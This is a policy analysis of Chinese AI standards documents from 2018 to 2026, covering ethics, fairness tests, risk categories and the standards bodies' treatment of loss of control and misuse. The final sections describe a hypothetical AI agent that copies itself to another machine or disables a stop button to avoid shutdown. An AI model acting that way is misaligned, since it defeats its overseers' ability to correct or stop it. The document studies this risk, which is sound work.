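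### CESI's white paper of July 2021

CESI published its 2021 white paper partly to put the guidelines into effect. Fifty-seven institutions contributed, nearly twice as many as in 2018. They included Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras, and the Chinese arms of Microsoft and IBM.

The 2021 white paper grew in most respects, but its treatment of ethics shrank. It has no counterpart to the 2018 section on safety, ethics and privacy. CESI lists ethics last among three problems facing AI applications and gives it two sentences. It writes that people are slow to understand the moral hazards of AI products, and that these products will cause more ethical problems because they lack sound ethical controls while gaining more power to make decisions on their own.

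The second sentence summarises the problem well and keeps the 2018 paper's link between autonomy and risk, but CESI dropped any account of what a developer should do. It may have thought that TC260's practice guide, then six months old, had dealt with this, but CESI's short passage on TC260 mentions only standards on biometrics, not the guide.

CESI addressed security in scattered places. It wanted measures to prevent criminals from abusing data and AI. It noted that models often perform much worse outside the conditions they were trained in, and that adversarial examples can fool them. It also found that China had no mature set of tests for how well AI systems work, and that the existing tests needed to become fairer and more authoritative. It described artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does not depend on knowledge of one particular field, as where the technology was heading,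 but did not associate this trend with any risk.

CESI knew that others were doing more. An appendix lists 31 standards and reports that SC 42 had published or was drafting. Ten come from the subcommittee's working group on trustworthiness and cover bias, explainability, risk management, the robustness of neural networks, and ethical and social concerns. China was taking part in this work, but its own list was very different.

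#### Ten priorities and five recommendations

CESI named ten standards it wanted to push forward soon. Eight are about making AI work and measuring how well it works, including standards for testing servers, sharing computing power, labelling data and compressing neural networks. One of the other two would set requirements for privacy-preserving machine learning, which covers techniques for training and using models without exposing the underlying personal data.

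The other is a model for assessing the risks of AI products, for use by developers, users and third parties. It was to define levels of risk capacity and a way to decide which level a product had reached. CESI's diagram divides AI risk into technology risk, management risk and application risk, and breaks these into more than twenty factors. Some are technical, such as robustness, bias and fault tolerance, and others concern the organisation. If a bank used a program to score loan applicants, an assessor would look at the data, the model, how the bank trains its staff, who is accountable, and whether anyone independent audits the results.

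This is a better basis for an ethics standard than anything in the 2018 paper, because it treats the organisation as a possible source of harm. The factors include controllability, privacy and the right to know. CESI does not define them, so their meaning would depend on the eventual standard.

The white paper closes with five recommendations:

- coordinate the work better across fields
- write key standards
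- run trials and set up a system for assessing compliance
- create "de facto standards", which companies adopt because everyone else uses them
- take a larger part in international work

None of the five mentions ethics, security or privacy. On the fourth, CESI calls a de facto standard the "assassin's mace" of industrial competition, a Chinese expression for a decisive weapon. CESI's rule for choosing key standards also worked against ethics, because drafters were supposed to start where China had an advantage and the technology was mature. In the same paper, CESI says one reason to have AI standards is that they can correct the tendency of ethics and safety standards to lag behind technology. Starting with mature technology would tend to preserve that lag.

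### What the 215 entries were

CESI's appendix gives the status of every standard on its list. The entries below are grouped by the eight parts of the national framework.

| Part | Published | In drafting or review | Planned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Foundations | 11 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| B. Supporting technologies | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C. Platforms | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| D. General technologies | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
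| E. Technologies in particular fields | 45 | 12 | 3 | 60 |
| F. Products and services | 26 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
| G. Industry applications | 46 | 10 | 2 | 58 |
| H. Security and ethics | 24 | 8 | 1 | 33 |
| Total | 162 | 43 | 10 | 215 |

Five standards appear twice, so the list really has about 210, but none of the repeats is in part H.

Security and ethics entries rose from 10 of 200 in 2018 to 33 of 215, or from 5 to about 15 per cent, but most of the 33 titles concern particular devices, systems and uses. Nine are about phones and other mobile devices or the servers behind them, six about industrial control systems, four about radio tags, and four about biometrics such as fingerprints. Two are about smart cards or digital keys, and two about the internet of things. Another four cover smart cities, smart homes, audio and video equipment, and passwords for connected devices.

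The remaining two entries have AI in their titles: the standard on privacy-preserving machine learning, which nobody had started to draft, and the risk assessment model. The 2018 list had one such title, so the number of entries plainly about AI rose by one while the number of security entries more than tripled. Neither of the two was finished, so by this measure TC260's 2019 finding that China had no established security standards for AI itself still held.

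Part of the rise also comes from counting older standards. Nine of the 24 published security standards date from 2016 or 2017, before the 2018 white paper. Most of these nine are about mobile devices, a subject that none of the ten security entries of 2018 covered.

The count also leaves out some relevant work. CESI lists safety standards for personal assistant robots and weeding robots under other parts, along with two planned standards on whether people can trust or rely on computer vision. An association's 2020 standard on protecting privacy in AI vision systems appears in a separate table in the white paper but not in the main list. Adding these would raise the total slightly but would not change the result for ethics.

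The only ethics entry is the risk assessment model, which was an association standard rather than a national one and does not mention ethics in its title. The standards bodies had 53 unfinished entries in mid-2021, so they had probably met the national target of research on more than 20 key standards, at least in number.

### A shared vocabulary

Most other standards depend on a standard that defines terms. If two assessors mean different things by "reliable", their results cannot be compared. China already had vocabulary standards for AI, which CESI dates to 2001 and 2006. They cover expert systems, speech, machine learning and neural networks, but all predate the methods behind today's AI.

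A replacement, GB/T 41867-2022, was being drafted when CESI made its list. CISS, a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University, says the standard was issued on 12 October 2022 and took effect on 1 May 2023. It includes the definition of an AI system that TC260 later adopted, but otherwise covers fairly technical matters. For instance, it defines an AI cluster as a set of AI computing units under unified control, where "control" means only that the machines run as one.

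The new vocabulary did not settle the definitions of the terms that matter most for safety. In its white paper of May 2023, seven months after the standard came out, TC260 reported that documents still defined important security properties differently. It asked for uniform definitions of reliability, explainability and fairness, and agreed ways to measure them. Measuring these properties may be harder than defining them. TC260 noted that there was no common test for whether a system was explainable, partly because the technology was changing so fast.

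TC260 meanwhile offered definitions of its own. It kept confidentiality, integrity and availability from ordinary cybersecurity, along with resistance to attack, and added five properties:

| Property | TC260's meaning in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Reliability | The system keeps working towards its set goals, with valid results, despite noise, interference or unexpected changes |
| Transparency | The AI stays visible and controllable during design, training, testing and deployment |
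| Explainability | People can understand how the data, algorithm and parameters affect the result |
| Fairness | The model neither favours nor discriminates against particular people or groups |
| Privacy | Development and use protect personal information and trade secrets |

Two of these differ noticeably from TC260's 2019 list. Fairness now depends on how the model treats people, rather than on what developers did, such as using representative data. This test is stricter and more useful, although TC260 still sets no limit on unequal results.

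Controllability was a separate property in 2019, but here it is part of the definition of transparency. The rest of that definition is about giving users information on a model's structure, parameters, inputs and outputs, so that others can audit and trace its development. "Controllable" (可控) therefore seems to mean that people can follow and manage how the AI is made. This is quite different from being able to stop a running system, and also from the 2019 meaning, which was preventing abuse. TC260 was still aware of the idea, since the same paper lists controllability among the concerns of international standards on trustworthiness.

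### The first national standard on AI security

TC260's standard on machine learning had a slower start. Shangguan, Hu and colleagues (2021) finished the draft for comments, *Information security technology-Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*, on 27 July 2021, six days after CESI put its white paper online. CESI's list omits the standard, although CESI was one of the 18 organisations drafting it. The others included Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Tsinghua University and the national computer emergency response team.

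The committee took comments from 4 August to 2 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Security specifications and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms*. That is about two months, compared with two weeks for the practice guide. Approval took much longer. In May 2023 TC260 still listed the text as awaiting approval, and called it China's first national standard on AI security. It appeared as GB/T 42888-2023 on 6 August 2023 and took effect on 1 March 2024, as recorded in SAMR and SAC's *Information security technology—Assessment specification for security of machine learning algorithms* (2023). (SAMR is the State Administration for Market Regulation, which SAC belongs to.)

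#### How an assessment works

The standard sets requirements and matching assessment methods for the technology and, separately, for services that use it. Two annexes add a third set for online services that recommend, rank, filter or generate content, or that use algorithms to schedule work. The annexes are normative, meaning that they form part of the requirements.

Suppose a company runs a news app and buys the model that ranks its stories from another firm. SAMR and SAC would call the firm that built the model a technology provider and the company with the app a service provider. An assessor would check the model against the technology requirements and the app against the service requirements. Because the app recommends content, the annexes would apply too.

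The assessor would also have to consider the algorithm's whole life cycle, which the standard divides into design and development, verification and validation, deployment and running, maintenance and upgrades, and retirement. A model could pass a test before launch and then go wrong after an update, so an assessor who looked only at the finished product might miss the problem. The assessor prepares, draws up an assessment scheme, carries it out, determines the results and writes a report.

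A hypothetical scheme for testing the news app's resistance to manipulation would first specify the model version, the attack to simulate and the change in ranking that counts as a failure. The assessor would then feed in slightly altered stories or clicks from fake accounts, compare the rankings with those from clean data, and record whether the company's defences caught the attempt. Setting the failure threshold beforehand makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result.

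TC260's earlier documents had no comparable provisions. The practice guide tells deployers what to do but gives outsiders no way to check whether they did it. SAMR and SAC intend the standard for companies assessing their own algorithms and as a reference for regulators' assessments. The CAC issued rules on recommendation algorithms in December 2021, while the standard was still in preparation. TC260 describes those rules as a response to illegal content, violations of users' rights and the manipulation of public opinion. Regulators could use the standard to check whether companies complied with them.

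However, its scope is narrower than the practice guide's. It is a security standard for algorithms, and a company could probably meet it without asking whether it should build the product. It also has no normative references, so it does not formally rely on the vocabulary standard issued ten months earlier. It gives its own definition of a machine learning algorithm, as one that improves performance by acquiring new knowledge or skills or by reorganising those it already has.

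Others soon built on the national standard. 四川省网络空间安全协会 (2025), a cybersecurity association in Sichuan province, drafted a standard for assessing the security of AI algorithms, intended to be consistent with both GB/T 41867 and GB/T 42888. An institute of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group led the drafting. The Sichuan text has a chapter on adversarial attacks and separate assessment methods for generative AI and for "discriminative" AI, which sorts or labels things. That division reflects how much the field had changed since the national standard was first drafted in 2021.

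### What appeared by the end of 2022, and what did not

The table follows the main items from CESI's 2021 list and the national guidelines. In two cases, the link between a project and a later standard is inferred from their similar titles.

| Item | Status in July 2021 | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| AI terminology | In drafting | GB/T 41867, October 2022 |
| Protection of biometric information | In drafting | Probably GB/T 40660, 2021 |
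| AI risk assessment model | In drafting, as an association standard | Probably T/CESA 1193, 2022 |
| Security of machine learning algorithms | Not on CESI's list | GB/T 42888, August 2023 |
| Privacy-preserving machine learning | Planned | Not on TC260's list of May 2023 |
| Ethics in health care, transport and emergency rescue | No entry | Not on TC260's list of May 2023 |

Standards on personal data advanced fastest. By the end of 2022, TC260 had published national standards on data from face, voice, gene and gait recognition, and another on data that cars collect. It could draw on new laws on data security and personal information, and the car standard directly supported a regulation on vehicle data. These standards protect people from some of the harms in the practice guide's "infringement" class, but they do little for someone whom a system has misjudged using lawfully collected data.

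The risk assessment model seems to have changed before publication. The 2022 association standard is about assessing the ability to manage AI risk, and TC260 lists it under security, with no mention of ethics. If it is the same project, China's only planned ethics standard of 2021 was published by the end of 2022, though its title does not identify it as an ethics standard.

No Chinese standard on TC260's 2023 list has "ethics" in its title. The list is about security, so a standard for hospitals or ambulances might exist elsewhere, but it does include related work by TC28, industry bodies and associations. SC 42, by contrast, finished its report on ethical and social concerns in 2022. That report was also being drafted when CESI made its list, so the subject was mature enough for a committee to publish on. It is an overview rather than a set of requirements, which is presumably easier to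 agree on.

By the national deadline of 2023, only part of the standards system was in place. TC260 had begun a security framework for AI computing platforms in 2022, and TC28's AI subcommittee had a project on AI management systems. After ChatGPT's release, TC260 prioritized generative AI and planned standards on training data and the people who label it. It also had an approved project on automated decisions that use personal information. Of the standards in preparation, this one came closest to covering the loan and hiring cases TC260 had raised in 2019, although it too was a security standard.

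In January 2024 the industry ministry, MIIT, circulated a new framework, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), and allowed two weeks for comment. TC260 returned to ethics in May 2026 with voluntary guidelines that had no national standard behind them.

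## How principles became risk categories

Few of the ethical concerns in these documents became standards. One reason may be how the drafters sorted risk, since the name a committee gives a problem affects who has to fix it and how. CESI sorted risks by topic in 2018. TC260 sorted them by asset and threat in 2019, and by kind of harm in its practice guide of January 2021.

### Topic, asset and harm

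CESI's three topics (safety, ethics and privacy) help identify gaps in the law, such as the limits of consent rules. In DigiChina's *Excerpts from China's 'White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Standardization'* (2018), CESI asks for a "clear and operable definition of privacy", which a legislature or a standards body could write.

The topics are less useful to people who build AI. CESI complains in the same chapter that the AI industry was not used to considering the needs of different stakeholders in its work. Its three headings do little to change this, because they don't identify the stakeholders or the stage at which developers should consider them.

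TC260's 2019 scheme assigns almost every problem to a part of the AI system, which usually makes it clear who can fix it. If the labels in a dataset are wrong, for example, the developer can go back to the company that supplied them. The scheme also separates sabotage from accidents. Its weakness is that its list of assets leaves out the people the system judges, so an analyst could check every asset without asking what had happened to those people.

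The practice guide sorts risks into five classes by the harm they do to people, so a woman refused a loan by a biased program could probably find her own case in the list. Categories of harm also make it easier to compare countries. In *China "standardises" AI ethics*, the law firm Freshfields found that the guide's concerns closely matched those in earlier frameworks from Singapore, Hong Kong and the European Union, and that the guide cited the OECD's AI principles. But a class such as "discrimination" covers both careless work and deliberate tampering, so an engineer can't tell from it where to start looking for the cause.

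### One admissions program, sorted three ways

CESI's 2018 example of a program that scores university applicants shows how much the choice of scheme matters. Suppose that, among applicants with the same exam mark, admissions staff used to accept 60 per cent of men but only 40 per cent of women. A developer trains a program to predict their decisions, and it learns to give women lower scores. Removing the applicants' sex from the data may not help, since the program could learn the same bias from details such as attendance at a girls' school. When the developer tests the program on old decisions it has not seen, it does well because those decisions contain the same bias.

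CESI treats this bias as an ethical problem under the principle of human interests. It warns that the bias will persist unless somebody corrects it, but does not say who should. The duties it attaches to the principle are mainly for lawmakers and those who educate the public about AI. The principle of liability might help a rejected applicant more, but only once a law had settled who was accountable.

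TC260's 2019 scheme classifies a skewed training set as a hidden danger of the algorithm model. TC260 says the skew usually results from misusing or ignoring statistical methods. One example is selection bias, which arises when someone picks data subjectively or not at random. The developer is therefore responsible, and the remedy is a diverse design team and representative data.

That remedy could easily fail here. The university's records may be complete and perfectly representative of its past applicants, but the decisions in them were unfair, and more records of the same kind would only train the program to reproduce the same preference more reliably. The developer would have to train the program to predict something else, or the university would have to give up automated scoring.

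If an outsider had altered the records to favour men, TC260 would call it data poisoning, and the remedy would be to filter the data and keep intruders out. CESI's topics and the guide's classes would not distinguish this case from the first, and the women would get the same low scores in both.

Under the practice guide, the fault is discrimination. According to Freshfields, the guide says organisations should not use AI as the sole basis for decisions in education, public services, finance, health or welfare. The university would have to involve a person in each decision. Developers should document important choices, such as datasets and algorithms, and users should have an easy way to complain.

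These are sensible precautions, but each has a weakness in this case. The person who checks the scores may be one of the staff whose past decisions taught the program to prefer men. A complaints channel works only if people know something is wrong, and an applicant sees only her own result. To find the bias, someone would have to compare the scores of men and women with similar marks. Nothing in Freshfields' recommendations specifically requires this.

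| | CESI, 2018 | TC260, 2019 | Practice guide, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the fault | Ethically biased decision | Bias in the model or its training data | Discrimination |
| Who has to act | Mainly lawmakers | The developer | The university, with records from the developer |
| Remedy | Clear liability and transparent data sources | A diverse team and representative data | A human decision, records and complaints |
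| Easy to miss | Who should correct the bias | Accurate records of unfair decisions | Where in the system the bias began |

Because the guide's classes overlap, the same program could also raise infringement or responsibility risks. A university would probably do best to use the guide to identify the harm and TC260's older scheme to find its cause. The risk assessment model that CESI planned in July 2021 came closest to combining the two, since it covered the data, the model and the organisation's behaviour.

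### Fairness and responsibility from 2018 to 2026

A principle can appear in a document as a value, a category, a duty or a test. A value is a statement that something is good, such as treating people fairly. A category is a named kind of harm or property of a system. A duty is something a particular party must do, and a test is a way for someone else to check whether the result is good enough. The table follows fairness and responsibility through the documents and notes what each document lacked.

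| Document | Fairness | Responsibility | Where the chain breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESI white paper, January 2018 | Value, with bias as an example of harm to human interests | Value, with duties left to future laws | Nobody has a duty to look for bias |
| General Working Group report, April 2019 | No separate principle in TC260's summary | Value | Fairness has no place of its own |
| TC260 white paper, October 2019 | Category and duty: diverse teams, representative data | Duty: keep records, allow audits, correct harm | No test of results, and no answer on liability |
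| National guidelines, July 2020 | Only a heading for ethics as a whole | Only a heading for ethics as a whole | No specific duty for either |
| Practice guide, January 2021 | Category and duty: no sole reliance on AI in fields such as education | Category and duty: record decisions, make risks traceable | No limit on unequal results |
| CESI white paper, July 2021 | Category: a factor in a planned assessment | Category: a factor in a planned assessment | The assessment is unfinished |
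| TC260 draft guide, January 2026 | Duty and part of a test: check the system against fairness indicators | Duty: name one person, record decisions | No pass mark |
| TC260 guidelines, May 2026 | Value, category and duty | Duty: keep AI traceable | No test in the official summary |

Fairness had become a duty by October 2019, but TC260 didn't propose even a partial test for it until January 2026. Under that month's draft, an organisation checks its system against indicators for fairness, reliability and other properties before deploying it. A note refers readers to the 2023 standard on assessing algorithms for advice on building a test dataset. The organisation apparently chooses the indicators itself, so a university could follow the procedure and still pick indicators that its admissions program already met.

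The choice of indicator makes a large difference. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a university, and 400 of the men and 200 of the women meet the entry requirements. If the university admits everyone who qualifies, qualified men and women have the same chance of admission, but 40 per cent of all male applicants get in and only 20 per cent of all female applicants. A committee has to decide which of these comparisons matters before it can set a limit.

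Since 2019, the principle of responsibility has carried a fairly clear duty to keep records. Compliance should be easy to test, because an auditor can ask to see them. Deciding who is liable is harder, which CCID attributes to complicated relations between the parties, decisions that people cannot understand or predict, and the concentration of data and algorithmic power. CCID also counts an unfair division of benefits and responsibility as a risk.

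A standards committee can't settle most of this because legislators and courts decide liability. The gap is therefore a less serious failing than the missing test for fairness. Good records would help a court under almost any liability rule, so a committee can reasonably limit itself to standards for record-keeping.

### Few measures and almost no thresholds

None of the three schemes shows an organisation with limited time which problems to deal with first. The practice guide does not grade harm, and the 2019 white paper has no scale for how likely or how serious an incident is.

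In the drafters' defence, guidance usually has to come before testable standards. Committees need to agree on what the problems are before they can measure them, and a number chosen too early might be wrong for most uses. TC260's later work gives this some support, since the committee published an assessment standard in 2023 and drafted a system of risk grades in 2026. Numbers can also be misleading, and in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), TC260 advises developers to "avoid focusing solely on metrics". For example, a university told to keep the gap between men and women below five points might stop trying to narrow it once it reached four.

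Still, ways of testing for bias were known in 2019. TC260 described an IEEE project on algorithmic bias that would include benchmarking procedures and criteria for choosing validation data. Another IEEE project was to give auditors definitions for judging the diversity of the data behind a facial analysis system. TC260 also reported that the General Working Group was already researching a standard on analysing and assessing AI's ethical risks.

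Voluntary guidance can still be specific. Freshfields compares the practice guide with advice on explaining AI decisions from the Alan Turing Institute and the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. The British advice has detailed recommendations and illustrations, and Freshfields found nothing close to them in the guide. TC260 had a fairly good excuse for leaving out thresholds, since it had to wait for agreement, but it could have included a worked example, such as the admissions program, without it.

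### Companies among the drafters

The companies that helped draft the white papers would be subject to the standards that followed. MERICS found companies in similar positions elsewhere. Two of the seven members of the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance were executives from JD.com, an online retailer, and Megvii, which makes facial recognition systems. Baidu and Tencent also sent proposals on AI ethics directly to China's leaders.

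Companies may write guidance that requires only what they already do. Some of the wording suggests this, including CESI's allowance for "core parameters" and TC260's 2019 definition of fairness. SESEC describes the May 2026 guidelines as distilling mainstream industry practice. Such guidance may improve the worst companies, but it requires little change from the rest.

This is only circumstantial evidence. A cautious committee of civil servants might have chosen the same words. Vagueness is also not always good for business, and the companies that CCID consulted wanted clearer definitions.

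It also makes sense to involve companies because they know how developers build these systems. Someone who has never trained a model might not realise how hard it is to remove one person's data afterwards, or which decisions a developer can realistically record. This is a good reason to have engineers on the committee, but it doesn't justify leaving other people out. To find the fault in the admissions program, a committee would need to know how admissions offices work and what rejected applicants can find out.

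A somewhat broader group drafted the January 2026 guide. TC260 lists the education ministry's information centre among the drafters, along with public bodies from health, transport and emergency management. These organisations know a good deal about how people use AI in their fields, but none of the named drafters obviously represents students or patients.

Ordinary people have had more influence through other routes. According to MERICS, a man sued a Hangzhou wildlife park in 2019 for making visitors use facial recognition to enter, and won. In a survey that year, more than 70 per cent of respondents worried about the technology's effect on their privacy. MERICS credits public anger with pushing regulators towards stricter rules on personal data. Bias is harder to protest against because the people it affects often cannot see it.

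### Whether voluntary categories change anything

MERICS found that, in mid-2021, Chinese companies' principles and research on AI ethics mostly lacked concrete measures, and that companies were often reluctant to spend time and money on safeguards. Megvii was an apparent exception. It had an ethics committee that was supposed to investigate problems, hear from whistleblowers and advise the board. But one foreign expert whom the company listed as a member said he had never joined, and MERICS could not tell whether the committee had changed anything.

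This is weak evidence about the practice guide, which was only about five months old at the time. But it shows that a company could publish principles, and even set up a committee, without much visible effect on its products. A guide with no inspections or penalties would probably have the same problem.

The incentive to comply is weakest when the customer is the state. MERICS reports that companies that had publicly committed to ethics also sold facial recognition and tools for analysing ethnic minorities to the security services. A tool that singles out an ethnic group for police attention seems to fall clearly under the guide's discrimination class. But the Chinese leadership puts security and stability ahead of individual rights, so a company had little reason to expect trouble for selling one, and better definitions would not have changed that.

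Supporters of voluntary guidance can argue that regulators may adopt it later. Freshfields cites a strong precedent: a voluntary specification on personal information that TC260 introduced in 2017 had become the basis of a draft law by October 2020. Freshfields thought the ethics guide might become the basis of law in the same way. The comparison is encouraging, although years of consumer anger also added to the support for the privacy specification.

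The ethics guide has not followed that path so far. TC260's guidelines of May 2026 are also voluntary and drop the five classes. Digital Watch's *China sets standards for AI ethics review and algorithm accountability* reports, however, that MIIT and other state bodies have introduced guidelines for applying the principles of fairness and accountability through technical review. Reviewers look at how developers select data and design algorithms and systems, which is closer to TC260's 2019 scheme than to the guide's list of harms.

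CCID has also suggested linking a company's access to finance and government contracts to how well it manages ethical risks. This could work without a new law and might influence companies that sell to the state. But banks and ministries would first need tests and thresholds for judging how well companies manage these risks, which the documents mostly lack.

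## How far the documents dealt with loss of control and misuse

TC260 listed controllability as one of eight attributes of AI security in 2019, and its 2021 practice guide treated loss of control as a separate class of risk. Both terms can cover what many AI safety researchers fear most, a capable system that pursues its own aims and resists correction, but they can also cover a program that keeps crashing or a working program used for fraud. Judging how seriously the standards bodies took advanced AI requires knowing which of these they meant.

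### Four meanings of control

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, meaning a program that carries out tasks by itself, to look after its computers. The company might want any of four things when it asks for an agent that is "under control":

- Reliability: the agent does its job even in unusual conditions, for example by installing updates without crashing the servers.
- Abuse prevention: nobody can turn the agent to bad ends, such as reading a colleague's email.
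- Intervention: a person can correct, override or stop the agent while it works.
- Containment: the agent does not pursue aims of its own against the people in charge, for example by copying itself to another machine so that nobody can switch it off.

These problems need different remedies. Testing improves reliability, while access rules and logs deter employees from snooping. A stop button helps with both, but it may fail against an agent with its own aims, which would have a reason to disable it. A document can therefore discuss control at length without addressing containment.

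The table sorts the main documents' wording by the four meanings. It omits the 2020 national guidelines, which list topics for standards and hardly describe risks. It also includes, for comparison, a 2018 white paper by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another research institute under MIIT.

| Document | Reliability | Abuse prevention | Intervention | Containment |
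|---|---|---|---|---|
| CESI, January 2018 | "Relatively safe decisions" in changing surroundings | Society should guard against abuse | Empty | Empty, though design goals should match most people's interests |
| CAICT, 2018 | Risks from immature technology | Risks from malicious use | "Emergency response", without detail | Empty, apart from a mention of old fears |
| TC260, October 2019 | Robustness, stable operation | The definition of controllability | Almost empty | Empty, apart from a survey of foreign principles |
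| Practice guide, January 2021 | Behaviour that makers did not foresee | Part of the "social risk" class | Users may refuse or stop (in the draft), and people share in major decisions | Not named, but the loss-of-control class is broad enough |
| CESI, July 2021 | Models that do worse outside their training conditions | Criminals' abuse of data and AI | "Controllability" as an undefined factor | Empty |

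Every document covers reliability and abuse to some extent. In CESI's 2018 section on safety, "control" mostly refers to the authorities' power over the technology. Because anyone with the right skills can build AI and its spread is hard to track, "another approach must be found to control AI technology", in DigiChina's translation. The concern is about who has AI, much like concern about who has dangerous weapons. TC260's definition of controllability reflects a similar concern, as it is about preventing abuse.

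The thin coverage of human intervention is harder to excuse than the lack of any on containment, because the need for a stop button does not depend on speculation about future AI. TC260 knew of the idea in 2019. Its survey of foreign work lists the European Commission's seven principles for trustworthy AI, the first of which is human agency and oversight. But none of TC260's eight attributes requires that a person be able to intervene. For "extreme situations", its planned standards would cover practical guidelines and recoverability (getting a system running again after an incident). The guidelines might have included a way to stop the system, but TC260 does not mention one.

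CESI's 2018 demand that AI's design goals match the interests of most humans is the closest any of these texts comes to containment. Researchers who worry about containment often start from badly chosen goals too, but they then argue that a capable system may resist when people try to change those goals. CESI does not make that argument. In its survey, TC260 reported but did not adopt a British parliamentary committee's principle that AI should never have autonomous power to "hurt, destroy, or deceive human beings".

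### CAICT on immature and malicious AI

CAICT's *AI Security White Paper* is a useful comparison because it was not a plan for standards and could discuss distant dangers more freely. In DigiChina's translation, it opens by recalling the three laws of robotics that the novelist Isaac Asimov proposed in 1942, and Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk's part in the Asilomar principles of 2017. CAICT uses these examples to show that people worry about security and ethics in every wave of AI development, especially when a technology is new.

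CAICT attributes the risks of AI to the technology's immaturity "at this stage" and to malicious use by humans. On this account, the risks from the technology itself should shrink as AI matures. Hawking and Musk's worry was nearly the reverse, since an AI that escapes human control becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. CAICT does not discuss this worry. In a passage about fixing black boxes and discrimination, it even recommends international research to help AI move from specialised towards general intelligence.

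The white paper also advises the authorities to guide public opinion and "reduce social anxiety". The passage concerns accidents with self-driving cars and robots still at the experimental stage, so it is not a dismissal of fears about uncontrollable machines. CAICT is more sympathetic to the Asilomar principles in its recommendations on ethics, which call for norms that constrain the goals of AI research, make AI more consistent with human values and help countries avoid an arms race. The first two aims could support work on containment, but CAICT does not connect them with any particular danger.

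This white paper also uses "controllable" in a fifth sense, which is not in the table. CAICT wants the "secure and controllable development" of sensors, chips and basic algorithms so that other countries cannot cut off China's supply. A Chinese-made system could fully meet this demand and still fail to respond to its operator's commands. A promise of "secure and controllable" AI in a Chinese policy document is therefore weak evidence of concern about any of the four problems.

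### Who misuses AI, and for what

The documents are more specific about misuse than about control, and TC260's 2019 white paper is much the most specific.

| Kind of misuse | CESI, January 2018 | CAICT, 2018 | TC260, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and fakes | Only a general warning about abuse | Synthetic content in online scams | Imitated voices, swapped faces, forged handwriting |
| Cyberattack | No discussion as a misuse of AI | Malicious AI as a threat to networks | Automated attacks, cracked verification codes |
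| Weapons | No discussion | Military risks, and a call to avoid an arms race | Weapons that choose and kill their targets |
| Manipulation of opinion | No discussion | A risk to the political system | Content matched to people's political leanings |
| Misuse by the state | Officials may use personal data improperly | No warning, and support for AI censorship | No warning |

One broad class in the practice guide, social risk, could cover all five kinds. That makes the guide complete in a way, but a company would learn more about what to guard against from TC260's earlier examples.

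#### Opinion and the state

CAICT lists the use of AI in public opinion among the risks to national security, but it also recommends using AI to monitor opinion online and to help people review "harmful" content quickly. It says that this monitoring improves social governance and protects national security. TC260 warns of manipulation that starts with inferring people's political views from their behaviour, which a government would also do to monitor opinion. Neither institution discusses how a government might misuse such a system, so whether profiling people's politics counts as misuse seems to depend on who does it.

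CESI's 2018 warning about officials and personal data is therefore unusual. When TC260 discussed intelligence work in October 2019, it treated the state as a possible victim, worrying that AI would help others extract China's state secrets. This focus may reflect the bodies' institutional positions more than their members' opinions, since TC260 now works under the internet regulator and a standards committee has little power over the police. Still, someone using TC260's categories to look for misuse could easily overlook misuse by the government.

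#### Biological and chemical weapons

Neither TC260's 2019 chapters on risk and standards nor CESI's 2018 section on safety, ethics and privacy mentions biological or chemical weapons, and the practice guide's five classes have no heading for them. The TC260 chapters do discuss autonomous weapons at some length.

It is understandable that the 2018 and 2019 papers did not discuss biological or chemical weapons, because the systems they describe recognised faces, translated speech and recommended products, and could not have guided someone through a laboratory procedure. But TC260 was already warning that AI was automating cyberattacks that used to require many highly skilled people. Much the same reasoning applies to making a pathogen or a nerve agent, a connection TC260 made in 2024.

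### Two readings of the period

These documents can be read as evidence that Chinese officials were worried about advanced AI from early on. Concordia AI's 2023 report pointed to CESI's phrase about a "threat to humans" and TC260's passage on "emergence". One could also cite CESI's warning that an AI system's decisions may have unforeseen consequences for humanity, and the practice guide's treatment of loss of control as a separate class.

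The other reading is that "loss of control" then meant unpredictable products and social disorder, such as a robot injuring somebody, a program giving results nobody could explain, or criminals using fake voices to cheat the elderly. On this view, the documents belong to the history of product safety and policing, and people who find fears of superintelligence in them are reading later concerns into the text.

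TC260's 2019 chapter on risk does not describe an AI system that pursues its own aims or resists correction. Its passage on emergence refers to "today's weak AI" and explains why algorithms are hard to understand. TC260 did describe such a system in its framework of September 2024, so the committee was able and willing to state this fear plainly once it had it. CESI's 2018 section on safety does not describe a system that resists correction either. It attributes unforeseen decisions to AI products whose makers failed to predict their risks.

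The practice guide supports the first reading better. Its class covers behaviour that makers and deployers did not foresee, do not understand or cannot control. An AI that escaped human authority would fit that description, but so would many more ordinary failures. The guide's purpose also suggests a concern other than advanced AI, since ordinary systems could easily cause all the harms that SESEC gives as the reason for writing it.

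The second reading is also flawed. "Social disorder" fits CAICT, which lists unemployment and threats to the political system, but not the practice guide, which has a separate class for social risk. CESI's demand about design goals goes beyond product reliability, because a perfectly reliable system can pursue a harmful goal.

Some people in China had thought about more dangerous AI, so a lack of awareness doesn't explain the gap either. Both CAICT and TC260 cited the Asilomar principles. In August 2020 Wang Yanyu, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk"), a paper on the forms that risks from "strong AI" might take. Wang argued that existing governance would largely fail to stop future risks from growing, since ethical rules might not hold and companies might not restrain themselves. In the subtitle, Wang describes AI risk as a research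 field that urgently needs to be opened up, which suggests that officials did not already have the matter under control.

The second reading is closer to the documents' wording, at least without the part about disorder. From 2018 to 2021, the standards bodies worried about AI that its makers could not predict or explain, and about people abusing it. They knew of the stronger fear but mostly left it out, perhaps because they expected human-level AI to be decades away and had nothing to test yet.

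### What changed in 2024 and 2025

The change began before TC260's frameworks, in December 2023, when CAICT published a white paper on global digital governance. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the paper linked hallucinations and "emergence" in large AI models to a risk of losing control of AI. Large language models such as ChatGPT were in wide use by then. TC260 had also used the word "emergence" in 2019, but to explain black boxes rather than to warn about loss of control.

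#### Framework 1.0

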